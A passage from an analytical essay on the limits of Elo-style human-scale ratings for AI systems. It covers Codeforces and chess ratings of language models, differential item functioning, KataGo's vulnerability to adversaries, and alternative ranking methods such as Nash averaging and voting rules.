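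In a Codeforces contest, people write programs to solve a set of problems, and the site runs each program on hidden tests. A correct solution earns fewer points if it comes later or after more failed attempts. Contestants then gain or lose rating points depending on how they placed. The Elo formula estimates the chance that one contestant will finish above another from the gap between their ratings.

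Researchers usually rate language models by estimating how they would have done in past contests, without entering them in live ones. Codeforces has banned AI tools during contests since September 2024, although *When the Scaffold Stays On* points out that it can't check whether people comply.

### Three ways to place a model on the scale

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI estimated a rating for an early version of o3 by simulating 12 whole contests held after the model's training data ended. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs and a learned scoring function picked ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed. To account for speed, OpenAI gave o3 the median points of the people who had solved the problem after the same number of failed attempts. The rating that made o3's places in the contests most probable was 2724, at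 the 99.8th percentile of contestants.

CodeElo, a benchmark from early 2025, submits a model's programs to Codeforces itself, so the site's own tests judge them. It then inserts the model into the official standings. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the formula for this kind of rating. If the model takes place m among people with ratings r_i, its rating r is the number that satisfies

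m = sum over all contestants of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

The right-hand side is the expected number of people who finish ahead of a player rated r. Strictly, a player's place is one more than that number, but this matters only near the top. If 1,000 people rated 1500 take part, a model in 91st place gets a rating of 1900, and a model in first place gets 2700, however far ahead of the others it finished.

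Failed attempts need some allowance, because a model can produce several programs at once and has no natural order for submitting them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of small models, handles this by averaging over all possible orders. If k of N programs are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is

(N − k) / (k + 1)

With one correct program out of eight, that is 3.5 failures. At 50 points each, they cost the model 175 contest points.

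The third method needs no standings. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating after the contest, chosen so that a person with that rating has an even chance of solving it. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) treat each problem as an opponent with that rating, so the Elo formula gives a model's chance of solving it. They then find the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures, with a bell-curve assumption about likely ratings that keeps the estimate finite if a model solves everything or nothing. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. They ignored solving time because they estimate that assuming instant typing inflates a model's rating by 200 to 300 points. OpenAI's o4-mini was rated 2116 with high reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1992 and DeepSeek R1 1442.

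### What the allowances are worth

These choices can change a rating more than a new generation of models does. Researchers have rated o4-mini under several conditions:

| Version of o4-mini | Conditions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | One attempt, no tools | 1793 |
| High effort | One attempt, no tools | 2116 |
| High effort | Contests from January to July 2025 | 2266 |
| Medium effort | Ten attempts, no tools | 2334 |
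| OpenAI's own figure | Several attempts, with a terminal | 2719 |

The 2266 rating comes from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and Zheng, Cheng and colleagues report the other four. They attribute most of the last 400 points to the terminal, which lets the model compile its code, run the sample tests and compare its answers with those of a slow but simple program. People do all of this in contests, so a rating obtained with a terminal is the fairer comparison, but they do nothing equivalent to choosing ten programs out of more than a thousand.

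The method for choosing which program to submit can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's o1-ioi, an earlier system tuned for programming, was rated 1807 with plain sampling. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection strategy raised it to 2214. *Solvita* (2026) reports the same effect for three newer models, which scored between 2700 and 2850 alone and above 3000 inside a software loop that plans, tests and revises their programs. A Codeforces rating therefore describes a model together with its set-up, much as a KataGo rating describes a network with a given number of visits.

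Zheng, Dong and colleagues measured three other influences, using five models and recent contests. Submitting the failed programs first instead of last lowered a rating by as much as 394 points, though the average effect on DeepSeek v3.1 was only 17 points with three attempts and 70 with nine. Repeating the same contests changed MiniMax-M2's average from 1832 to 1483, while Kimi K2's stayed within 30 points. In one contest for top players, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1348 points.

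The third influence they identified was the contest's division. Codeforces runs contests for different levels, from Division 4 for beginners to Division 1 for experts. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, and Kimi K2 was rated 2389 in Division 1 but 1501 in Division 4. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. The ten models they tested averaged 1422 in Division 4 and 1111 in the contests that combine Divisions 1 and 2.

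The difference between the two methods probably explains much of this conflict. In an easy contest many people solve nearly everything, so missing one problem can drop a model hundreds of places, and a rating based on places falls sharply. A rating based on problem difficulty falls much less. Zheng, Dong and colleagues also used only two contests per division. Still, if both methods measured the same ability on the same scale, they should at least agree on which contests suit a model.

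Averaging over many contests removes chance variation but not the effect of testing conditions. DeepSeek R1's published rating was 2029, which a later report revised to 1530 for the same version of the model. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues rated R1 at 1442.

### When equal ratings don't mean equal chances

Premise 5 requires measurement invariance, which can be written as a formula. At any given ability, the chance of success must not depend on the group:

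P(solves the item | ability, group) = P(solves the item | ability)

An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. For example, native speakers may correctly answer a mathematics question in complicated English more often than other pupils who are just as good at mathematics. The comparison has to be between people of equal ability, because a difference in the groups' average scores may only mean that one group is better at mathematics.

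On Codeforces, the groups are people and models. If every problem were 200 points harder for a model than for people, the model's results would look the same as a weaker contestant's, and its rating would still predict them. The rating becomes less reliable when some kinds of problem are harder for the model than for people and others are easier.

Suppose a test has two kinds of problem. The hard ones, rated 2400, call for long standard techniques, and the easy ones, rated 1600, call for one fresh idea. A person rated 2000 should solve 9% of the hard problems and 91% of the easy ones. A model solves 80% of the hard problems and 20% of the easy ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, both solve half of it and both get a rating of 2000, although they mostly solve different problems. The mix then decides the model's rating:

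| Share of hard problems | Person's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2000 | 1528 |
| 50% | 2000 | 2000 |
| 80% | 2000 | 2472 |

LiveCodeBench Pro contains real cases of this. A team that included olympiad medallists sorted its 584 problems by the techniques they require, and the researchers rated the models separately on each kind. With high effort, o4-mini had an overall rating of 2116, but it was rated 2495 on segment trees, a standard structure for answering questions about ranges of data, 1923 on problems that scan a list with two markers, and about 1500 on interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge's software.

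The other models had similar profiles. They did well on problems that needed only a known template or a careful derivation, but most fell below 1500 on problems that required a new insight, such as those about games or greedy choices. People's ratings varied less across problem types.

Reasoning and extra attempts also helped more with some kinds of problem than others. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, was rated nearly 1,400 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart in combinatorics, but barely higher on several kinds of problem that depend on insight. Extra attempts helped most with game theory, greedy algorithms and problems with many separate cases, where a lucky guess can pass. Allowing ten attempts therefore changes a model's relative strengths across problem types as well as its overall rating.

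The researchers also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also had 45 more programs that failed the sample tests printed with the problem, partly because it could not run its code. Differential item functioning requires a comparison close to this one, between people and a machine of roughly equal measured ability, and here the two failed for different reasons.

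### Do human difficulty ratings predict machine failures?

OpenAI's report on o3 lists how many of the 1,162 programs for each problem were correct, so readers can compare the model's success directly with the problem's difficulty for humans. The table leaves out two of the 102 problems because their listed difficulties look like mistakes.

| Human difficulty rating | Problems | Average share of correct programs | Lowest | Highest |
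|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1400 | 28 | 90% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1700–2200 | 18 | 55% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 2300–2600 | 19 | 38% | 0% | 96% |
| 2700–2900 | 11 | 29% | 0% | 91% |
| 3000–3500 | 24 | 1% | 0% | 12% |

The averages fall steadily, so difficulty for people predicts difficulty for o3 well over a large set of problems, but poorly for single problems. One problem rated 2900 had 690 correct programs, while another rated 2000 had only one. A person rated 2000 would solve the problem rated 2900 about once in 180 tries.

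Some of the scatter would also appear in people. A difficulty of 2000 means that half of contestants with that rating solve the problem, but any one of them might solve it every time or never. The 1,162 programs are repeated tries by one model, so nearly all or nearly none of them should solve a given problem. The LiveCodeBench Pro results are therefore stronger evidence, since they show failures that depend on the kind of problem and recur across models.

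Tasks that are about equally hard for people can also differ in difficulty for an AI. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) used three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. Contestants averaged between 36.8 and 38.5 out of 100 on each task, while the AI averaged 24.9 on one and 67.0 on another. The AI scored highest on the oldest task and lowest on the newest, so its training data may have included the older ones.

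In word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed some of the same words, including ones most people found. They missed "loll" 98% of the time, for example, though more than 83% of people found it. Puzzle difficulty also matched more closely among the models than between any model and people. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, found that models were generally more accurate on puzzles that people solved more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that people failed in all three attempts.

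There is some evidence, however, that models represent something close to human difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 60 models and could recover human difficulty labels for mathematics contest problems with a correlation of about 0.88. Difficulty measured by models' own results was much harder to recover. During one model's training, the human-difficulty signal grew stronger as accuracy improved. But a model can represent how hard a problem is for people and still fail on different problems than they do.

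### Past the best human contestants

The 2025 ratings are now out of date. In LiveCodeBench Pro's first results, no model solved any problem rated above 3000. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had solved 23.1% of the hard problems from the second quarter of 2025 and had a Codeforces rating of 2590, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. That month, an AI system finished first in three live Codeforces rounds.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 points at IOI 2026, against 498.3 for the best human. The system competed live, under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the human contestants. In later runs without its special preparation, it averaged 521.7 and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so its worst run would have placed just below the top contestant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder,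 a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems and beat every finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, another leading contest.

These results are better evidence than any estimated rating that AI can beat the best people at programming contests. A rating can add only so much to them, because a player who always finishes first has no definite rating, just as a program that wins 100 out of 100 games has none. With the formula for places, the rating depends on how many people entered and how strong they were. With the formula for difficulties, it depends on the hardest problems, whose difficulty ratings are based on the few people who solved them.

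### A chess player that can lose without a checkmate

Language models have done much worse on the human scale in chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first had each of more than 50 models play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, the model could use commands to show the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid command, or if it took ten conversation turns without moving.

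Only models trained to reason scored above 50%, and o3 with medium effort was the only one that won every game. The other models rarely lost to a checkmate:

| Result against the random player | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost for failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

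The strongest models then played Dragon 1, a version of the engine Komodo with 25 skill levels. Its makers estimate that level 1 corresponds to about 250 on chess.com and that each further level adds 125. Kolasani and colleagues held these ratings fixed and gave each model the rating that best fit its results. The top model, o3 with low effort, was rated about 758, slightly above the average chess.com player. OpenAI had rated an early o3 at 2724 on Codeforces.

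Apart from the usual doubts about engine settings as anchors, such a rating has a problem of its own if the model sometimes forfeits. A chess website doesn't let people make illegal moves, so human ratings there include almost no losses of this kind. Suppose a model plays like a person rated 1500 but forfeits a quarter of its games, about the average for reasoning models against the random player. Its rating then depends on the opponent:

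| Opponent's rating | Score in completed games | Score including forfeits | Resulting rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 50% | 37.5% | 1411 |
| 1000 | 94.7% | 71.0% | 1156 |
| 500 | 99.7% | 74.8% | 689 |

This model can't score above 75% against any opponent, however weak. Its rating combines the quality of its moves with its reliability, and no human rated 689 plays anything like it. The score with forfeits is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the model without modification, while the score without them better shows how well it understands chess. This example doesn't explain o3's rating of 758, though, because o3 had no forfeits against the random player.

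The prompt also affected the scores. With low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% against the random player in the standard set-up and 96.7% when the prompt contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move. Under the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 410 points. Removing the list of legal moves raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 86.7% but lowered Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7% to 36.7%. With only 30 games per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

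In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) also found that forfeits distorted the results. They tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and some were rated below a random player, mainly because they failed to produce legal moves. Several made illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when given a list of legal ones. No model beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on Lichess.

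The same model can receive very different ratings in different set-ups. In Kaggle's 2025 chess exhibition, o3's estimated human-scale rating was 1686, more than 900 points above its LLM CHESS rating, although the amount of reasoning may also have differed. Newer models play better than o3. The leader in the chess ratings by Plomecka and colleagues, which are not anchored to human ratings, is about 700 points above it.

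### Puzzle skill without chess skill

Researchers often test chess models on puzzles, which are quicker than games. Lichess rates each puzzle by how people do on it, so a model's puzzle results can look like a measure of how well it plays chess by human standards. Judging playing strength from puzzle results is reasonable for people, because those who solve hard puzzles have usually played a lot of chess.

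Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization*, tested whether the link holds for language models by training KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with the best move. The best version solved 74.5% of 300 puzzles that required a checkmate in one to three moves. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had trained on games, commentary and chess websites, solved 16.1%. Stockfish at its lowest skill level solved 63.7% and can play a whole game, whereas Tang describes KinGPT as having no ability beyond puzzles.

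A second version of KinGPT, trained on positions from complete games instead of puzzles, found the best move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions and gave a legal move in only 28.3%, compared with 98.5% for the puzzle-trained version. Tang takes this as a sign of brittleness. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training data, because the game-trained version was trained on about 55,000 positions and the puzzle-trained version on more than 13 million.

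The wording of the prompt affected general models of similar size in different ways. Adding the position's evaluation raised one model's rate of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% and cut another's from 19.3% to 3.1%. A human player who was told that there was a checkmate in two would still know how the pieces move.

Tang also questions an earlier claim that a model called ChessLLM could play full games at a rating of about 1530. The rating came from matches against the three weakest levels of Stockfish, and ChessLLM had up to ten tries at each move. Its developers haven't released the model or enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

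### The case for human scales

There are good arguments for using these ratings instead of success rates. Anyone who follows programming contests can interpret a rating of 2700, while "solved 37% of the problems" means little to someone who doesn't know the problems. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues give an example from their own results. With high effort, o4-mini earned its highest rating on segment-tree problems, well above its rating on two-marker problems, even though it solved 37% of the segment-tree problems and 75% of the two-marker ones. The ratings took into account that the segment-tree problems were about 850 points harder for people.

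That correction relies on human difficulty, which is in question under premise 5. If segment-tree problems are hard for people mainly because they require a lot of memorised code, they may not be hard for a model. The rating of 2495 would then be accurate about which people the model would match on such problems, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model has the skill those people needed.

Kolasani and colleagues add that a rated game is hard to saturate, because researchers can always raise the engine's level. In chess, stronger engines can still separate models that have passed the best human players, but those models' ratings no longer correspond to any person's.

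The strongest argument for human-scale ratings is their link to known people. OpenAI showed that its method for rating o3 works for people by using it to recover human contestants' ratings from their results. The equivalent test for a model would be whether its rating from one set of problems predicts its results on another. How well it does so depends on whether the two sets contain the same kinds of problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a model that performed above 2600 in one Codeforces round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems in eight attempts at each.

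Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating fell from above 2300 to about 1900 over a series of recent contests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. They suggest that organisers had begun to choose problems that are hard for models, to frustrate contestants who cheat with AI. If so, a model's rating can fall even though its ability hasn't changed. Cheating also affects the human ratings that anchor the scale, because the ratings of contestants who cheat successfully partly reflect the AI they used.

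## What could be reported beside or instead of one number

Researchers have proposed replacements for the Elo rating and additions to it, but none solves the problems with all five premises. New ranking methods mostly address non-transitive results and uneven pools (premises 1 and 4). They reanalyze the same games, so they can't correct a bad anchor or reveal an attack that nobody has tried.

### Checking whether the ratings fit

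The simplest remedy is to keep the rating and test premise 1 by checking how far the results depart from the additive pattern that Elo assumes. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* fits Elo ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival Go program, Zen. Three of these eight programs beat one another in a loop: a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which judges positions), a version with a policy network (which proposes moves), and Zen.

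| Pairing | Actual score of the first | Score predicted by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, with one extra pair of coordinates, predicts all three correctly.

A rating list could state how many such loops its pool contains. The count needs a baseline, because chance also produces loops. If three players are exactly equal and each pair plays one decisive match, the results form a loop a quarter of the time. A pool of 39 players has 9,139 possible triples, so it is useful to compare the count with the number of loops in tournaments simulated on the assumption that the fitted ratings are true.

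Another check is to leave out all games between one pair of players, fit the ratings to the rest, and see how well they predict the omitted results. Leaving out random games is a weaker test, because the fit still uses other games between the same players. Both checks cover only players in the pool, so neither would have revealed KataGo's weakness before the cyclic adversary existed.

Plomecka and colleagues ran a related check on Game Arena's overall ratings. In simulation, they removed each of the 39 models in turn and let the scheduler choose new games for it. The top three models' ratings fell by 61 to 71 points, although their published margins of error were only about 8 points either way. The simulated scheduler had given the returning models a larger share of close match-ups, and a single rating can't fit ten games when a model's strength varies between them. Chance was not the cause,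 because using expected scores instead of random results moved no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points. Published margins usually cover only chance, so a second figure for the effect of the schedule would be useful.

The equivalent check for premise 2 is to use several anchors and publish the result from each. The AlphaZero replica's three ratings ran from 3174 to 3813, and an average would have hidden that disagreement. Extra anchors require extra matches, and they help only if their own ratings come from different sources, because engines rated on the same list share any error in that list.

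### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* also proposes Nash averaging, which stops duplicate players from affecting everyone else's ratings. Its example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 99% probability. If all three play each other equally often, they get the same Elo rating. Then an organiser adds a copy of C, and all four players meet equally often.

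| Player | Total before the copy, out of 2 | Total after, out of 3 | Elo rating after, with C at 0 | Nash average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.01 | −90 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.99 | +90 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | – | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

With a copy of C added, Elo predicts that B will beat A 74% of the time, although A still wins 99% of their games. Nobody's play has changed, but two-thirds of A's games are now against players that beat it, and two-thirds of B's are against players that it beats. If C and its copy each played half as many games against A and B, the three original ratings would be equal again. Adding the copy would also not have changed the ratings if the results had been additive.

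Nash averaging works out for itself how much each opponent should count:

1. Two imaginary managers each choose a team, which is a set of probabilities for fielding each player. A manager's payoff is the average log-odds of the player they field beating the other manager's.
2. The method finds a team that no other team can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
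3. A player's Nash average is its average log-odds against that team.

Before C is copied, A, B and C each have a weight of a third in the team. Afterwards, C and its copy have a sixth each, so C's style of play still counts for a third. The log-odds of a 99% chance are 4.6, so A's Nash average is (1/3 × 4.6) − (1/6 × 4.6) − (1/6 × 4.6), which is zero.

Copies also distort Elo ratings when there is no loop. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%. This matters for pools of language models, which often contain several versions of the same model. Researchers have also used Nash averaging to choose opponents, as in *Emergent Coordination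 Through Competition*, where they selected a fixed set of test teams from a larger population.

Nash averaging needs results for every pairing, but solving the managers' game is then a routine calculation. Its worst fault is that a tiny change in results can change the ratings greatly. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives an example in which A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a loop and all get a Nash average of zero. If A has the tiny edge, the best team is A alone, so only results against A count. B then drops to 260 rating points below A, while C stays level with A even though it loses 82% of its games against B.

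Nash averaging can also give no weight to most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to an eight-task 2023 benchmark of language models, treating the tasks as opponents. GPT-4 came first on every task but one. Nash averaging gave that task 86.5% of the weight and a second task the rest, which left GPT-4 tied for first with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

Nash averaging has a similar problem with the loop of KataGo, the cyclic adversary and a 10-kyu amateur. Given their rating leads over one another, the unbeatable team is 78% adversary, 14% amateur and 8% KataGo, and all three get a Nash average of zero. These equal scores describe the loop correctly, but they would not help someone choose a sparring partner for a professional.

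### AlphaRank

AlphaRank is another method from game theory that allows for loops. It models a population in which players gradually replace those they beat. A player's mass is the share of time it would dominate the population in the long run. Players in a loop share the mass, so the method doesn't force them into an order.

It also needs a complete table, which rules it out for large pools. Lanctot and colleagues wanted to rank 52,958 people who had played Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. AlphaRank and Nash averaging would each have needed a table with more than 10^32 entries.

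On a small pool, AlphaRank can serve as a check on Elo. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, tested whether language-model agents give better answers if they can revise their own instructions after discussions. Those that could scored higher on Elo, on a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, and on AlphaRank mass, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three methods is used. But all three figures come from the same judged comparisons, so they would share any bias in the judging.

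### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues (2023) propose treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the players, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. The rankings record only who did better, not by how much, so evaluators don't have to compare points in one game with seconds in another. They can also choose how much each task counts.

The choice of rule matters because rules have different guarantees. One is that a Condorcet winner, a player that beats every other player in a majority of votes, comes first. Another is that adding near-copies of a player doesn't change the order. A third is that if two separate sets of voters choose the same winner, the combined set chooses that winner too.

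| Voting rule | Condorcet winner comes first | Copies make no difference | Agreement carries over | Work for m players grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, approval | No | No | Yes | m |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | m² |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | m³ |
| Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No | m! |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | A power of m |

No rule that names a definite winner can have both the first and the third guarantee. Maximal lotteries, the method Lanctot and colleagues favour, avoids this limit by giving probabilities instead of a definite winner. It resembles Nash averaging but uses vote margins in place of log-odds.

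In practice, the choice of ranking rule may hardly matter. In a comparison of eight programs on 54 Atari games, all nine rules tested ranked Rainbow first. Only A3C changed places relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth.

The Kemeny–Young rule has an especially clear aim. It looks for the order that disagrees with the votes on the fewest pairs of players. But the number of possible orders grows very fast, and 16 players already have about 2 × 10^13. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each player a rating θ. For every vote that places player a above player b, they add a penalty of

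1 / (1 + exp((θ_a − θ_b) / τ))

and then adjust the ratings to make the total as small as possible. The penalty is close to 0 when the ratings agree with the vote and close to 1 when they don't, so the total is roughly the number of disagreements. The constant τ sets how sharply the penalty switches between the two. In an Elo fit, by contrast, the penalty for an upset keeps growing with the rating gap, so lopsided results can pull the ratings much further.

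If two voters rank three players in the order A, B, C and three voters rank them C, A, B, then C beats both A and B by three votes to two. Elo still puts A first, because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six, whereas Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that the best possible ratings always put a Condorcet winner at the top, but the usual search for those ratings can get stuck at a worse solution. Across 12,680 sets of votes, it put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, and in 56% of cases with more. The ratings also show only the order: a player rated 60 is ahead of one rated 30, but the gap doesn't predict a score, so the method can't provide the forecasts that Elo does.

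Soft Condorcet Optimization and Elo were compared on Diplomacy by ranking people from 28,049 games and predicting the finishing order in 3,000 others. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would get about 10.5 pairs wrong. Elo got 8.34 wrong on average, and Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10. Even this small difference slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because 8.10 was its lowest error on the test games, after which the error rose again. The players averaged only about four games each, so every method had little data on each player.

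Researchers can also combine ranking methods. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-stage ranking of 16 programs. AlphaRank orders them within each game, and Soft Condorcet Optimization merges the orders from all the games.

### The 2026 comparison

Lanctot and colleagues compared many of these methods in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026). In each round, most methods picked a task and two agents at random, received both scores and produced a new ranking. The researchers averaged each method's error over 10,000 rounds, which favoured methods that found the right order quickly. The artificial data had eight agents and 50 tasks, and each task's ranking of the agents was a distorted copy of a known true ranking. The real data came from eight agents, including a human expert and one that played at random, on 57 Atari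 games. The table gives the error for the top three places, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Artificial, similar tasks | Artificial, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, fitted to all results at once | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Voting, with a representative choice of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
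| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Elo was never the best method, but it was never far behind. Averaging scores worked very well on artificial data and badly on Atari. Nash averaging did badly everywhere, probably because it concentrated on the few tasks where agents scored worst. (Its Atari figure comes from a version that updates after each result.)

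Soft Condorcet Optimization's lead on Atari is less impressive than it looks. Atari agents have no known true order, so the researchers used the order that disagrees least with the 57 games, which is exactly what Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find. Its lead was also smaller when all eight places in the ranking were counted, with an error of 0.008 against Elo's 0.011. The agents were compared by their scores and did not play one another, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods handle counter-strategies.

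### Reporting an attack beside the rating

Processing ordinary games differently cannot repair premise 3, because an opponent that can exploit the program may not be among the players, so a developer has to look for one. The most direct way is to train an adversary against the finished program and publish the adversary's win rate and the computation it needed. Some researchers already report both Elo ratings and exploitability, as Ding's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, does for agents trained for a fighting game.

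For the strongest KataGo network of 2022, known as Latest, a joint report could look like this:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Program and settings | KataGo's Latest network, 4,096 visits per move, computer scoring rules |
| Rating | At least 4500 on the Go Ratings scale, where the best human had 3845 |
| Pool | Versions of KataGo and ELF OpenGo |
| Anchor | ELF's 20 wins in 20 games against four professionals; a cautious reading lowers the rating by 123 points |
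| Test on held-out pairings | None |
| Attack | A newly trained adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Cost of the attack | 14% of the computation used to train Latest, with unlimited queries to its network |
| Effect of more search | The adversary won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits |
| Adversary's strength against people | About 17 kyu |
| Use by people | A 6-dan amateur learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot |

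The report has to include the adversary's own strength, because a score of 97.3% would be unremarkable for a better Go program. The last entry matters most to anyone who wants to know whether people can win. A reader who saw only the rating would conclude that they can't, while the attack result alone would suggest that KataGo is weak.

The adversary also has to be new, because KataGo's later networks learned to beat the original adversary but remained vulnerable to retrained versions of it. Training a new adversary for each release is expensive, and its failure is only weak evidence that the program is secure. The final defender from the nine-round experiment almost always beat one adversary at 4,096 visits, but a different adversary often beat it, even when the defender searched far more deeply. If an attack fails, a report should state the effort spent and the methods tried, and not call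 the program secure.

### Ability profiles

A profile gives several scores instead of one, which helps with premise 5. For example, o4-mini's programming ratings by type of problem show a gap of about 1,000 points between segment-tree and interactive problems, which its overall rating doesn't show. Someone who knows how people with the same overall rating do on each type can see where the model differs from them.

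Profiles of broader abilities depend on more judgement. For Game Arena's skill profiles, 15 AI researchers scored how much each game requires each of six abilities, such as planning and social reasoning. Plomecka and colleagues then counted a model's results in each game more heavily towards the abilities that game requires most. Choosing different abilities or experts would produce a different profile from the same games. The six scores are also not independent measurements. Chess requires planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, so a model that is unusually good at chess scores higher on all three, and the profile can't show which of them it is good at.

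The scores are also relative. Plomecka and colleagues rescale each ability so that the best model in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a new best model can lower the other models' scores. To compare a model with people, they would need people to play the same ten games. A plain list of ratings by game avoids the experts' judgements, but readers then have to work out what a good result at checkers implies.

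### The case for a single number

The best argument for Elo is that the alternatives seldom improve much on it. Its ranking was reliable in the 2026 comparison, and in Tang and colleagues' tests, methods that give each player a single strength rating usually forecast results better than a more complex model. Lanctot and colleagues, who proposed one of the alternatives, credit Elo in their 2024 paper with having a simple rule, estimating the score between any two players, and being able to update ratings after a single game. Readers can also sort a list by one number, but not by a six-part profile or a table of attacks.

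Estimating a single strength for each model also saves money, because results against shared opponents help to settle the order and let the scheduler skip many games. Game Arena's 147,015 episodes cost about $1.44 million, while playing all the scheduled pairings to their full limit would have cost about $3.81 million. Methods that look for unusual match-ups can't skip games as safely.

These are good reasons to keep using Elo to rank programs. They are much weaker as a defence of human-scale claims, because all the evidence about order comes from players within a pool, and the dispute is over whether the ratings extend to people outside it. Providing the missing information often takes little work. Naming the settings, pool and anchors takes a few lines, and a test on held-out pairings uses games that have already been played. Only testing against a new adversary takes a lot of work, and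 developers need that test if they claim that no human can beat the program, but not if they only want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's.
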